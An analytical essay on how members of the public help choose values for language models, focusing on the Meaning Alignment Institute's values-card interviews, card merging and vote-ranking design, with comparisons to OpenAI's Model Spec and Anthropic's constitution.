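# How members of the public choose and refine values for a language model

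## What are people asked to choose, and why ask them?

Developers of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude train them to answer in some ways and not others. Since 2023, several projects have asked members of the public to help choose the values behind that training. Some had people vote on short principles or rank finished answers. The most detailed design comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group that interviews people about what they pay attention to when making a hard choice, then has them compare the resulting values.

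*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the Institute's trial with 500 Americans, which used three deliberately divisive prompts. In one, a user writes that she is a Christian girl considering an abortion and asks what she should do. A model could give medical facts, ask how she feels, point her to a pastor or a clinic, set out the arguments on each side, or decline to advise. Each of these replies favours something, even declining, which leaves her without help. Her request doesn't determine which reply to give, because she asks what to do without saying what should count.

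A more intelligent model would not remove the problem. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success can be tested objectively. Intelligence does not settle which trade-offs a model should make between values. OpenAI has made some of those trade-offs itself. Its current guidance, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says the model should help a user reflect and may raise consequences she has overlooked, but should not treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as a decision she has made. Many people would find that sensible in the girl's case, but someone who thinks her church's teaching should govern the choice might disagree, as might someone who wants the model to give a straight opinion.

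### How a choice of values reaches the model

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. It gets a settled way of handling the girl's question only in a second stage, post-training, which developers can steer in two main ways.

One method is to have people, usually paid labelers, rate several answers to the same prompt by comparing them. The developer trains a separate "reward model" on those comparisons to predict a single score for any answer, then adjusts the language model until its answers score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the labelers tend to prefer replies that mention a pastor, such replies become more likely for that prompt and others like it, without anyone having to write down the reason for the preference.

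The other uses a constitution, a written list of principles for training a model. In Constitutional AI, the method that Anthropic developed for Claude, a language model reads the principles and produces the comparisons itself, which replaces much of the human rating. According to Fortune (2026), the model also uses the document to criticise and revise its own answers. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is 84 pages long and more explanation than list. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude’s Constitution* that they generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, though they keep a few absolute prohibitions. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the text to make synthetic training data and to rank responses.

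OpenAI's comparable document is the Model Spec. It combines fixed rules with defaults that users and developers can change, and it sets out whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI writes it mainly for human readers, while Anthropic writes its constitution mainly for Claude.

All of these supply an alignment target. In the loose sense, this is a document or data structure that sets out how a model should behave and that the model is then trained to satisfy. Klingefjord and colleagues define it more strictly, as a data structure that a developer can turn into an objective function (a score that the model is trained to raise). A set of ratings fits the strict definition, and so does a constitution once a model grades answers by it.

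Training does not always succeed. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* reports that Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, told a Harvard audience he would not promise that Claude follows its constitution every time. So even when members of the public help to write the target, the girl may still get a reply that misses it.

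### Who writes the target, and the case for asking others

Company staff mostly write the documents that set out how a model should behave. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Two Anthropic employees, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, led the writing of Claude's constitution, with contributions from colleagues, outside reviewers and several Claude models. Ratings of model responses look more democratic because many people produce them, but Klingefjord and colleagues point out that these people are a small set of contractors who follow instructions from an even smaller set of employees.

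*Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a 2023 launch post from the Meaning Alignment Institute, argues for involving more people in choosing a model's values. A model that only obeys can do harm, for instance when rival political parties each tune one to stir up their own voters and erode the other side's support. A model that sometimes refuses, or suggests something better, needs a notion of what is better, and the Institute doubts that millions of people would accept a notion that a small team at OpenAI had chosen alone. This is a concern about legitimacy, meaning whether the people affected accept that the result was reached properly.

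There is also an argument from knowledge, which to my mind of an ordinary reader may be the more persuasive of the two.

Someone who has faced the girl's decision may know what helped and what hurt, and a policy team may have nobody who does. Klingefjord and colleagues argue more generally that people who become parents or doctors develop values particular to those roles, and that no short list written in advance would contain those values.

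Participants, though, see only the conversation they are judging, while the developer has to consider the effects of giving the same reply to millions of people. OpenAI gave this as a reason for not adopting public preferences directly, using mass political persuasion as its example. The objection is reasonable for political content but weaker for the girl's question, where the reply mainly affects her.

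### Four things to ask about

A developer that decides to ask people can show them at least four kinds of thing, which are listed in the table. The whole answers and the criterion in the table are invented examples. The rule comes from Anthropic's 2023 public exercise, and the value paraphrases one that a participant gave in the Institute's trial.

| What people judge | Example for the abortion case | What a participant does |
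|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | A reply suggesting that she talk to her pastor, next to one that lists clinics and counsellors | Ranks the replies |
| Rules | "The AI should not give advice." | Votes for or against |
| Criteria for an answer | "Tells her that the decision is hers" | Scores the criterion, or writes another |
| Values | Helping her find people in her life whose experience could give her perspective | Describes what they attend to in such a choice |

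Whole answers are the easiest to judge, and they are what users see. But a ranking doesn't show the reason behind it. Two people can both put the pastor first, one because she thinks the church has authority over the question, the other because the pastor may be the only adult the girl trusts. If the next user is not religious, those two reasons lead to different replies, and the ranking doesn't show which to follow. OpenAI ran into this problem in *Collective alignment* (2025), where researchers and a reasoning model had to infer general changes to the Model Spec from judgements of single conversations. The company conceded that this process was inexact, and it did not check the final proposals with the participants.

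Rules are general from the start, and people can vote on them quickly. But it is unclear what "The AI should not give advice" would mean for the girl. Taken literally, the rule ends the conversation, but if it bans only medical advice, it leaves nearly everything open. Klingefjord and colleagues doubt that two people who vote for the same rule necessarily have the same value in mind. They were promoting a rival method and chose their examples to suit it, but OpenAI makes a similar complaint about its own drafting, that "Be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure.

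Criteria, which researchers often call rubric items, are much less vague. Two readers can usually agree on whether a reply tells her that the decision is hers. But each rubric item is written for a particular prompt, so somebody has to write new ones for the next prompt.

The Institute relies on values, in a narrower sense than single words like "freedom" or "tradition". It means the things a person looks for when choosing and cares about for their own sake, and it records them on a short "values card". One such value, looking for people with more experience, could apply both to the girl and to a student thinking of leaving university. Few people describe their values this way without help, so a chatbot has to question them and write up their answers, which puts a language model between the person and the record.

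What people are asked to choose also affects how much disagreement an exercise finds. Klingefjord and colleagues set "pro-choice" against following the word of a religious leader, and it is hard to imagine a reply that satisfies both. They then list what participants said they would attend to, including encouraging the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda and helping her find someone wiser to talk to. A single reply can do both. They conclude that many conflicts of value are illusory in this way.

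That may be right, but the example can also be read less favorably. A participant who believes that abortion is wrong might want the model to tell her so, and a card about finding wise elders does not record that wish. The interview may have found what she cared about beneath the slogan, or it may have replaced a contested view with a milder one that nobody minds. Much of the case for the method depends on which of these happened, and we can't tell from the example alone.

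Recent changes in the developers' documents make it more important to settle what people are asked to choose. A vote on rules suits a document made of rules better than it suits Claude's present constitution, most of which describes considerations for the model to weigh. Klingefjord and colleagues anticipated in 2024 that a developer could simply ask for "wise" answers and rely on what the model has already learned about wisdom. They thought this could work, but worried that nobody could then inspect which values the model was using or know whether they were better than average.

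### From the grants of 2023 to the documents of 2026

OpenAI prompted much of this work in 2023 by offering grants for experiments in democratic input. The Meaning Alignment Institute won a grant for a design it called Democratic Fine-Tuning. It ran its American trial that year and published the paper in 2024, after renaming the process Moral Graph Elicitation. The paper covers how to collect and combine values, but leaves training a model on the result to later work. Also in 2023, Anthropic tried Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public proposed principles and voted on them online.

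OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024. When it revised the Spec in February 2025, it reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted much broader public input (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*). The collective alignment study followed in August 2025, with over 1,000 participants living in 19 countries. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model OpenAI had instructed to apply the Spec. This does not amount to public approval of the Spec, because the participants did not review it directly. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that came out of the study, deferred some, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

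The Model Spec of 29 October 2026 is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm reduction, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits within which developers and users can steer the model. OpenAI has invited the public to comment on the values and the trade-offs between them. The respondents select themselves, so they are a different group from a recruited sample.

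Anthropic has mostly consulted people it picked. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed the 2026 constitution, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, from May 2026, describes talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hoped "might inform" the constitution. Askell said in W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that she hopes to consult as widely as possible, including the major religious and political groups in the United States and then people in other countries. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and one of the reviewers, noted that Anthropic does not present the document as a constitution "flowing from the governed".

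At both companies, outsiders give advice, but staff make the decisions. OpenAI can point to particular changes that began with a survey of ordinary people, and Anthropic's accounts of its current constitution describe advice from invited reviewers and scholars. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, left open whether outside examiners of Claude's constitution would ever have meaningful authority to amend it. OpenAI listed as a limit of its 2025 study that people had judged behaviours in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. It called for deeper methods that give people more context and more time to deliberate.

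## What counts as a value, and how is a card written?

The Meaning Alignment Institute uses "value" in a narrow sense, to mean a criterion that is used in choice and is not merely instrumental. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a close friend. You check that a place is open, and you look for one that allows the intimacy you want with this person. You care whether the restaurant is open only because you can't eat there otherwise, so that criterion is instrumental. Looking for intimacy is a value because intimacy is part of what you think a friendship should be.

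The definition goes back to the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea of "strong evaluation". In his 1977 essay *What is human agency?*, Taylor (2012) asks what we attribute to ourselves as human agents that we would not attribute to animals. He starts from Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their own desires. For example, a smoker can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting one.

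Strong evaluation adds a judgement of worth. According to Laitinen, in *Strong Evaluations and Personal Identity*, a person who evaluates strongly prefers an option because she thinks it better in itself, whereas a weak evaluation rests on what she happens to want. "Strong" doesn't refer to the intensity of a desire, since people can disapprove of their strongest desires. The worth can be moral, aesthetic or spiritual. A strong evaluation can be mistaken, because the worth of an option doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to it. Laitinen adds that these evaluations make up a person's practical identity, her sense of what matters and what direction to take. An addict, for example, may have a craving without regarding it as really hers.

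The Institute's definition is looser than Taylor's. Taylor gives the choice between an exhilarating holiday in the north and a relaxing one in the south as an example of weak evaluation. Laitinen points out that exhilaration and relaxation have some small value of their own, so both would pass a test that excludes only instrumental criteria. Klingefjord and colleagues tighten the test by asking for something the person wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish". Laitinen also classes strong evaluations as stable, deeply held preferences, and on that reading the Institute itself introduced the sharp distinction between values and preferences.

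### Preferences, goals, rules and slogans

The Institute makes that distinction because a preference, such as a ranking of replies, doesn't show the reason behind it. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that attempts to align AI still tend to treat preferences as concrete forms of values, and that philosophers increasingly see problems with this. A goal, such as getting your friend to forgive you, looks more like a value, but Klingefjord and colleagues want the value behind it, because people often treat goals as strategies for pursuing a value.

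Rules and slogans cause more trouble in practice, because people offer them first. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's report on the American trial, groups both as "ideological commitments" and looks for a reason behind each. For instance, a participant who says "her body, her choice" may be thinking that people have to live with the decisions they make.

The Meaning Alignment Institute cites the World Values Survey to support its view that many conflicts of value are illusory. In the survey, 60,000 people rate their agreement with statements, such as the claim that we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. They aren't asked what faith or science makes possible in their lives, and the Institute suspects that those answers would overlap more than the ratings do.

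### From attention to a card

Klingefjord and colleagues ask what people attend to when choosing, in order to find their non-instrumental criteria. They draw on theories that treat a choice as a series of small decisions to keep or discard an option. Someone looking for a restaurant rules out the closed ones, then perhaps the loud ones, and what she looks at along the way shows which criteria she is using.

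Each thing she looks for is an "attentional policy". A policy is "constitutive" if she considers attending to it part of living well, not merely a means to making the choice. Klingefjord and colleagues then define a value more precisely as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

A values card shows one such set under a title and a short summary. One prompt in the trial came from a parent whose ten-year-old son wouldn't do his homework, and one of the resulting cards is titled "Igniting Curiosity". Its summary is that ChatGPT should spark genuine curiosity in the user and help them do the same for others. The list beneath includes signs of genuine curiosity, opportunities to guide the user towards their passions, and moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. A text chatbot couldn't observe the last of these. Klingefjord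 and colleagues ask people which values they would use in responding themselves, and acknowledge that the best values for a language model may sometimes be different.

In a talk on the work of Klingefjord and colleagues, the speaker told the audience to look at a card's list and said they could ignore its title and description, which the system generates. A word like "honesty" shows why, because it turns into three cards.

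| Card | What the person tries to do | What the person attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | Match each statement to the evidence, and revise it readily | Doubts that come from the limits of their methods; the difference between fact and speculation |
| Honest Exchange | Head off misunderstandings and invite the other person's view | Precise phrasing; details that fill out the picture; openings for the other person to share what they know |
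| Embodied Authenticity | Speak in line with their authentic self, even when it's hard | Sensations of openness or constriction; moments when words clash with an inner sense of truth |

Suppose a friend asks three people, each guided by a different card, whether her plan to open a café will work. The first might say that no one can know much about how a new café will do. The second might ask which part of the plan worries her, and the third might admit to a bad feeling about it. A vote on "be honest" would probably count all three as agreeing, but the cards let someone check whether they share a value.

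Even a detailed card needs interpretation. In a comment on *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, the post that announced the work on the forum LessWrong, a reader argued that the choice of format mainly changes how much people settle in a form others can inspect and how much they leave to the model's common sense. The honesty cards usefully settle more in that form, but a model still has to judge what counts as a precise phrasing.

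### The interview

A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed the participants in the trial. Each participant first picked a prompt: the girl's question, the parent's, or a request to describe the weapons that the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The chatbot asked for help in working out how ChatGPT should respond to questions like that one, and asked what the response should take into account. Many people reply with what ChatGPT should say, so Klingefjord and colleagues gave the chatbot four strategies for getting from that verdict to what the person attends to.

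It usually begins by asking what the participant pays attention to when she makes similar choices by the value she seems to be describing. If she answers with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what she looks at when she decides that the rule is right, and what the rule is meant to make possible. If she gets stuck, it can ask for a story from her own life in which she lived by this value or a similar one. If that doesn't work, it can ask about someone she admires for embodying the value, and what that person would notice.

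Klingefjord and colleagues think that these questions make it harder for outsiders to plant values in people. Someone can learn a slogan from a rousing speech, but only a person who regularly chooses by a value knows in detail what she looks for. This argument is plausible when the participant tells a story of her own. It is weaker when she describes someone she admires, because she then has to imagine what that person pays attention to, and she could get that from a good speech.

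Once the chatbot has a list of policies, it is supposed to check that they are constitutive. *Part of Being*, a guide to writing cards, shows how demanding such a check can be. The writer should make sure that the person lives this way because it is directly part of a good life for them, and not because of a fear or a goal such as making money or gaining acceptance. Internalised norms and ways of meeting other people's expectations don't qualify. Attending to the things the policies name should also feel meaningful in itself, rather than prepare the person for a meaningful experience later. A sincere believer who describes her faith mainly as obedience could therefore fail this check.

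A separate prompt turns the list into a draft card, which the participant can edit until satisfied. In the trial, 97% of the 500 participants ended up with a card, including people who had begun with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". So most Americans can apparently complete the interview. The figure is weaker evidence that the cards are good, because the chatbot had instructions to keep asking questions until it could confidently write one.

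### Merging cards that express the same value

If every participant kept a separate card, nobody could tell which values people shared. The Institute's software therefore keeps a pool of "canonical" cards, which starts empty. When an interview produces a new card, the software converts its attentional policies into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and looks for canonical cards nearby. It ignores titles and summaries at this point. A language model then judges whether any of the nearby cards expresses the same value. Klingefjord and colleagues set four conditions, and a pair of cards has to meet all of them:

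- Someone following one list would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other.
- A person who produced one card would feel that the other fully captures what she cares about.
- The cards have roughly the same level of detail.
- The people behind the cards would regard any remaining difference as an oversight, and would agree to update both cards to match.

The new rule for deciding whether two values are the same is stricter than the one the Meaning Alignment Institute proposed in 2023, which would have treated values as identical if they led to the same choices in the same situation. Two people might both pick the quiet restaurant, one to talk intimately and the other to savour the food. The old rule could have merged their values, but the new one keeps them separate because the two people attend to different things.

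If the software finds a match, the participant sees the canonical card in place of her own draft and says how well it represents what she cares about. If it finds none, her card joins the pool. Roughly 485 people reached a card, and the pool ended up with 85, an average of between five and six people per card. When Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants afterwards, 95% felt that their merged card represented them well, and the designers believe they can raise this to 99%. That is a good result, since merging could easily have erased the differences between participants' values. But a participant who never saw her own draft can't easily judge what the merged card left out.

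### The card called "Religious Adherence"

Klingefjord and colleagues publish one interview in full. They had used a language model to rate how ideological each participant's first answer was, and this participant's answer scored highest of all those about abortion. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have the abortion. She explained that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that the girl would be committing murder.

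The chatbot replied that she seemed to value life as sacred and to act on religious teachings, and asked for a personal story. She cited the commandment against killing instead. When the chatbot asked again, she said that in college, when she was already a Christian, she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She said she had since matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice.

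The chatbot asked what stood out when she looked back. She mentioned how scared and worried she had been, that she now thinks about how others would feel, and that she had not fully considered the outcome of her actions. She added that the Bible gives guidance for almost any situation. The chatbot asked whether consulting it made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she agreed.

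It then showed her a card titled "Religious Adherence". The summary was that ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs. The list had four items: situations where those beliefs guide the user's decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that align with the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them.

She said this was exactly right, as long as the user was a Christian. She believed other religions were false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep to their faith would violate her own. The chatbot answered that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users, and that ChatGPT would respect the beliefs of people of other religions equally. She refused because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false god. The chatbot then asked her to consider only ChatGPT's conversations with her. She replied yes, but only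 with fellow Christians, and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

The chatbot's reassurance was wrong. The chatbot had opened by asking how ChatGPT should respond to other people, and the Meaning Alignment Institute was aiming for a single model that people of all parties and cultures could consider wise. The missing condition does no harm for the girl's question, because she is a Christian. But the designers want cards to apply to new situations, and a model that followed this card with a Muslim user would do what the participant had repeatedly said she could not accept.

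The sanctity of life also disappeared during the interview, although the chatbot had recognised it in its first reply. It fits Taylor's account well, because whether an option would end a life is a criterion for choosing, and the participant plainly did not care about it as a means to something else. The definition of a value therefore did not require dropping it. A card could have listed signs that an option would end a life, and other participants could then have accepted or rejected the card knowing what it stood for.

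The card also includes hardly any of her own experience. The method is supposed to collect details like her fear, her thought for others and her regret at not thinking ahead, and these might help a model talk with a frightened student. The only consequences the card mentions are those of not adhering. The resulting card looks rather like the internalised norm that *Part of Being* tells card writers to exclude.

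Klingefjord and colleagues say the conversation succeeded in gathering the participant's constitutive attentional policies and substantially reducing the ideology in her answer. One interview can't show how often such losses occur, and a current model might question her more skilfully than GPT-4 did in 2023. But it would still need some way to handle her belief that other religions are false, because a card records what to look for, not claims about what is true.

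### Does the filter remove something people care about?

In its launch post, the Meaning Alignment Institute explained that it had designed the interview to screen out collective goals, and that "white supremacy" would not count as a value. The chatbot would keep looking for a more relatable motive behind it, such as protecting one's community, until the person agreed that this captured the underlying value. Most people will be glad if this keeps white supremacy out of a language model, but the same filter applies to anyone with a firm view about how others should live.

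For many people, a religious or political commitment matters in itself, not just as an expression of some milder concern, and Taylor's own work supports them. *Charles Taylor*, a post on the lit-ideas mailing list that summarises part of his book *Sources of the Self*, gives being Catholic or Quebecois as examples of commitments that orient a person. It quotes Taylor's view that living within such frameworks is "constitutive of human agency". The Institute also uses "constitutive" to describe what a card should keep. If being a Christian is part of who the participant is, a card that suits a believer of any faith leaves out some of what she cares about.

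The pro-choice side loses something as well. "Her body, her choice" is a claim about who has the right to decide. An opponent of abortion could agree that people have to live with their decisions without conceding anything, because that is a remark about consequences.

Part of the difficulty is what Klingefjord and colleagues count as ideology. They define an ideological statement as one that aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another. The participant's first answer hardly fits, since it was about what one girl should do. But in the prompt for rating answers, they told the model to look more broadly, for political slogans, attempts to persuade, and strong normative judgements about the lives of others. Almost any sincere conviction that abortion is wrong will include such a judgement.

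The designers reply by distinguishing a position from the values that led someone to it. A person may favour flat organisations because she values hearing out the disempowered, because she thinks large hierarchies are inefficient, or only because her friends favour them. Klingefjord and colleagues say that the interview can recover the value where there is one. They also asked participants whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they care about. People whose first answers were highly ideological agreed about as strongly as everyone else. This is evidence against the suspicion that such people felt cheated, but their cards may still have left something out, because a person can recognise herself in a card that covers only part of her view. The woman in the transcript, for example, first called her card exactly right and then objected to it.

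A fuller reply came in December 2025 in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), whose main contributors include the Institute's researchers. The paper calls for "thick models of value", which are ways of representing values that specify the form a value takes but not which values people hold, much as a grammar constrains how sentences are built but not what people say. A slogan such as "Abolish the Police" or "Family Values" may signal political allegiance, or it may be shorthand for a considered position on community safety or child welfare. A system that stores only the text can't distinguish the two, so whoever is best at spreading phrases gains influence over the model.

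This is a good argument against collecting raw statements but a less convincing defence of the interview. A grammar allows one person to say that life is sacred and another to deny it, whereas the interview turned the first statement into a card about adherence. Edelman and colleagues accept that some preferences come from ideological affiliation and have no value beneath them, and say the method filters these out. In a footnote to its earlier trial report, the Meaning Alignment Institute put this a little differently, writing that when there is no value beneath a rule, the chatbot tends to find something else that really matters to the person. The card may then describe something she sincerely values without explaining the rule she started with.

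Edelman and colleagues also report that trial participants who wanted an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" found, on reflection, that they attended to chances for the girl to consult trusted mentors and ways to connect her choice to her own faith and conscience. That may be true of some participants, but the woman in the published transcript never mentioned mentors or conscience. The part about faith and conscience is closer to "Faith-anchored personal growth", a card that other participants judged wiser than the woman's own.

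Their paper contains the start of a better answer, because thick models are meant to cover norms as well as values. One way to recognise a norm is that a community practises or accepts it, and the participant's rule against abortion would pass that test. An exercise could record the rule as a norm for Christians who share her reading of the Bible, with her condition attached, next to a card about what she notices when someone is frightened. But Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, and their main worked example, Moral Graph Elicitation, has a format only for values.

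## How do participants pick among other people's cards?

After the interview, participants in the American trial saw cards from other people's interviews and marked the ones they thought wise for ChatGPT to consider. Someone who had picked the girl's question about abortion might see cards about faith, informed choice and finding a mentor, and could mark any of them.

The Meaning Alignment Institute hoped this screen would reproduce some of what happens when people deliberate in person, where they learn from each other and come across wiser values than their own. It chose the word "wise" to steer people away from picking whatever served them or their group. Its launch post says in one place that participants select the "wisest" cards, which means comparing them, and in another that they decide which cards are wise to consider, which means judging each one separately. The trial used the second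 version.

The Institute originally planned to store each mark as a vote that a value applies to a prompt. By 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues were describing the screen as an extra step in their study, and they identified the winning values from a later stage in which people compare two cards. The marks still helped decide which cards later participants saw, and they are the main evidence that a card can be useful outside the situation it came from.

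### The rule that fills the screen

The pool grew to 85 cards, too many for anyone to read in a session with a median length of 15 minutes. The software therefore chose six for each participant:

1. It took the 12 "hottest" cards, meaning those with the most votes per showing.
2. It added the 12 newest.
3. It ranked these candidates by how close their embeddings were to that of the participant's own card, and showed the closest six.

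Six cards are about 7% of the final pool. The share was similarly small in a Taiwanese consultation on ridesharing described in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022), where the average participant voted on about 5% of the comments.

Dividing a card's votes by the number of times it was shown is better than just counting votes. *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* (Janssens and Van De Putte, 2026) criticises the many civic platforms that list proposals by number of likes. New proposals keep arriving, so proposals' scores are hard to compare unless the platform accounts for how often people have inspected each one.

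The third step causes a different problem because it shows different cards to different audiences. Suppose a card tells ChatGPT to strengthen the user's loyalty to her church. The software mostly shows it to people whose own cards are about faith, and half of them mark it. A card about weighing up options goes to a wider mix of people, and 40% mark it. The first card counts as hotter, although the second might easily have won if everyone had seen both. People with very different values also seldom judge each other's cards on this screen, though those judgements would be the most useful for finding values that both sides accept.

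### What a mark leaves out

Suppose a participant marks "Informed Autonomy" and "Faith-anchored personal growth" and leaves the other four cards blank. Her marks don't show which of the two matters more to her, whether she feels strongly about either, or what she would think of the 79 cards she didn't see. They also don't show her reasons, whereas the rubrics in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) let a reader inspect why a crowd preferred an answer.

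The blanks are ambiguous too. She may have left "Religious Adherence" unmarked because she thinks it would harm the girl, because she thinks it harmless but irrelevant, or because she had stopped reading. Each reason lowers the card's votes per showing by the same amount. *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* (Hausladen, 2026) proposes a simple remedy for civic platforms, where residents choose among hundreds of spending proposals. Residents can support a proposal, reject it or rate it neutral, and any of the three responses shows that they have seen it. A neutral button on the card screen would at least separate "no" from "no opinion".

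### How early votes buy more showings

Suppose cards A and B are equally good, in that 40% of people who saw either one would mark it. Each is shown five times while it is among the newest. By luck, three people mark A and one marks B. Suppose also that a card must be marked in at least 35% of its showings to stay among the 12 hottest.

| | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|
| First five showings | 3 marks (60%) | 1 mark (20%) |
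| After leaving the newest list | 40 more showings, 16 marks | No more showings |
| Final record | 19 of 45 (42%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

Anyone reading the final record would conclude that people liked A twice as much. Such a bad start isn't rare, since a card that 40% of people would mark has about a one-in-three chance of getting one mark or none the first five times people see it.

This rule tends to correct for lucky early votes but not unlucky ones. If A's early votes had been a fluke, more showings would have lowered its rate until it dropped off the hottest list. B is no longer shown, so its rate stays at 20%, and it can return only if enough other cards fall below that rate.

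How serious this was in the trial depends on how many times a new card was shown. About 485 people produced 85 distinct cards, so if new cards arrived at an even rate, each would have stayed among the 12 newest while about 68 people took part. Each screen showed six of 24 candidates, so a new card would have been shown about 17 times in that period. A card with 40% appeal has only about a 5% chance of scoring 20% or lower over 17 showings. By this rough estimate, the rule looks tolerable for an ordinary card. It is harder on an unusual card, which gets fewer showings before it leaves the newest list because few participants have a card close to it.

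Experiments on popularity feedback mostly concern songs and news stories, but they give an idea of how much luck can affect what becomes popular. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts had 14,341 people browse 48 unknown songs by unknown bands. Some chose independently. The researchers divided the others into eight "worlds" that started out identical, and showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among the people who chose independently. Which songs succeeded also varied from world to world. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them at random over a grid. The best songs still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely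 did well.

That experiment combines two influences, seeing what others chose and seeing popular items first. Klingefjord and colleagues mention no vote counts on their screen, so only something like the second applies. Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, tested the effect of ordering by itself, which is closer to this case. They asked people to recommend science stories from a list and varied how they sorted it. A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower down. When they sorted by number of recommendations, the order had almost stopped changing after about 50 users. They ran this version twice from the same starting point, and among the most appealing quarter of the stories, the votes in the two runs were consistent with no correlation.

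The Institute's rule should do better than Lerman and Hogg's popularity list because it uses a rate, votes per showing, instead of a total, and reserves places for new cards. Votes per showing is an estimate of quality. In the markets modelled in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, ranking songs by such an estimate produced more downloads than ranking them by past downloads or at random. But a designer may want to learn what people think of all the cards, rather than increase downloads. For that purpose Lerman and Hogg recommend random order, which they say gives the least biased estimates but shows people a lot that doesn't interest them.

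That drawback looks manageable with only 85 cards. If each of the 485 people had seen six at random, each card would have been shown to about 34 people from a cross-section of the participants. A larger exercise could borrow from Hausladen, whose design moves a proposal up the list when people have seen it less than half as often as the average proposal. In a simulation based on Munich's participatory budget, this spread attention more evenly than the usual ways of sorting.

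Adding vote counts to the screen would be a mistake, even in an exercise meant to help people learn from each other. In an experiment on a news site, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (*Social influence bias*) found that a positive earlier rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely. They had randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News, so differences in the comments' quality can't explain the effect. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, found that visible counts had about half as much effect on votes as position or content did. The counts also changed people's judgement of stories they had opened: users recommended 66% of the stories they clicked on when counts were visible, compared with half when they weren't.

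Even with only six cards, their order may affect which ones participants pick, and shuffling them would be easy. On a question-and-answer site studied in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when the site listed it first than when it shuffled the answers.

### Do the cards carry over to other situations?

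Klingefjord and colleagues also used the selection screen to test whether cards are useful beyond the prompt they came from. Each participant saw cards from all three prompts and was asked the same question about every card, whether it would be wise to apply it to the prompt they had chosen. Someone thinking about the girl's question could therefore see a card that came from the prompt about the boy who wouldn't do his homework, or the one about the weapons of 6 January.

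Participants picked cards from their own prompt 38.2% of the times they saw one, and cards from other prompts 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise. If the cards were tied to their original situations, people should have picked mainly those from their own prompt. If participants saw about 2,900 cards in all, half of them from other prompts, chance could have hidden a real gap of three or four percentage points, but is very unlikely to have hidden one of ten.

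Another explanation is that people picked both kinds equally often because they could hardly tell them apart. Much of what the chatbot wrote is hard to object to. Under "Igniting Curiosity", for example, the model should look for opportunities to guide users towards their passions, which sounds pleasant in almost any conversation, even one where it wouldn't help. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the rules that do well in public votes are often vague or vapid. Warm, well-written cards might have the same advantage.

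People left more than three-fifths of the cards unmarked, so they weren't approving everything. But 38% of six cards is a little over two, and a participant who marked two or three agreeable cards on any screen, without thinking much about the girl, would produce the same pair of figures.

I think the similarity filter is a more basic problem than either reading. The software had already chosen the six cards closest to what the participant had said herself. If her own card was about finding wise elders, she would have a good chance of seeing a card about role models from the homework prompt, but probably not one about describing weapons accurately. The cards she saw from other prompts would mostly be ones that already suited her. The result then supports a narrower claim, that when a card from another situation resembles a person's own value, she is as willing to use it as one from her own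 situation. That is useful to know, but it tells us little about how the average card would fare in a new situation.

The equality is also slightly awkward for the rest of the theory. If values are as specific to roles and situations as Klingefjord and colleagues believe, cards from a participant's own prompt should have at least some advantage. The researchers could reply that the three prompts are similar because they all ask how to talk to someone. But then the test barely tried the cards on different kinds of situations, and a prompt about medical triage or dividing an inheritance would have been more informative.

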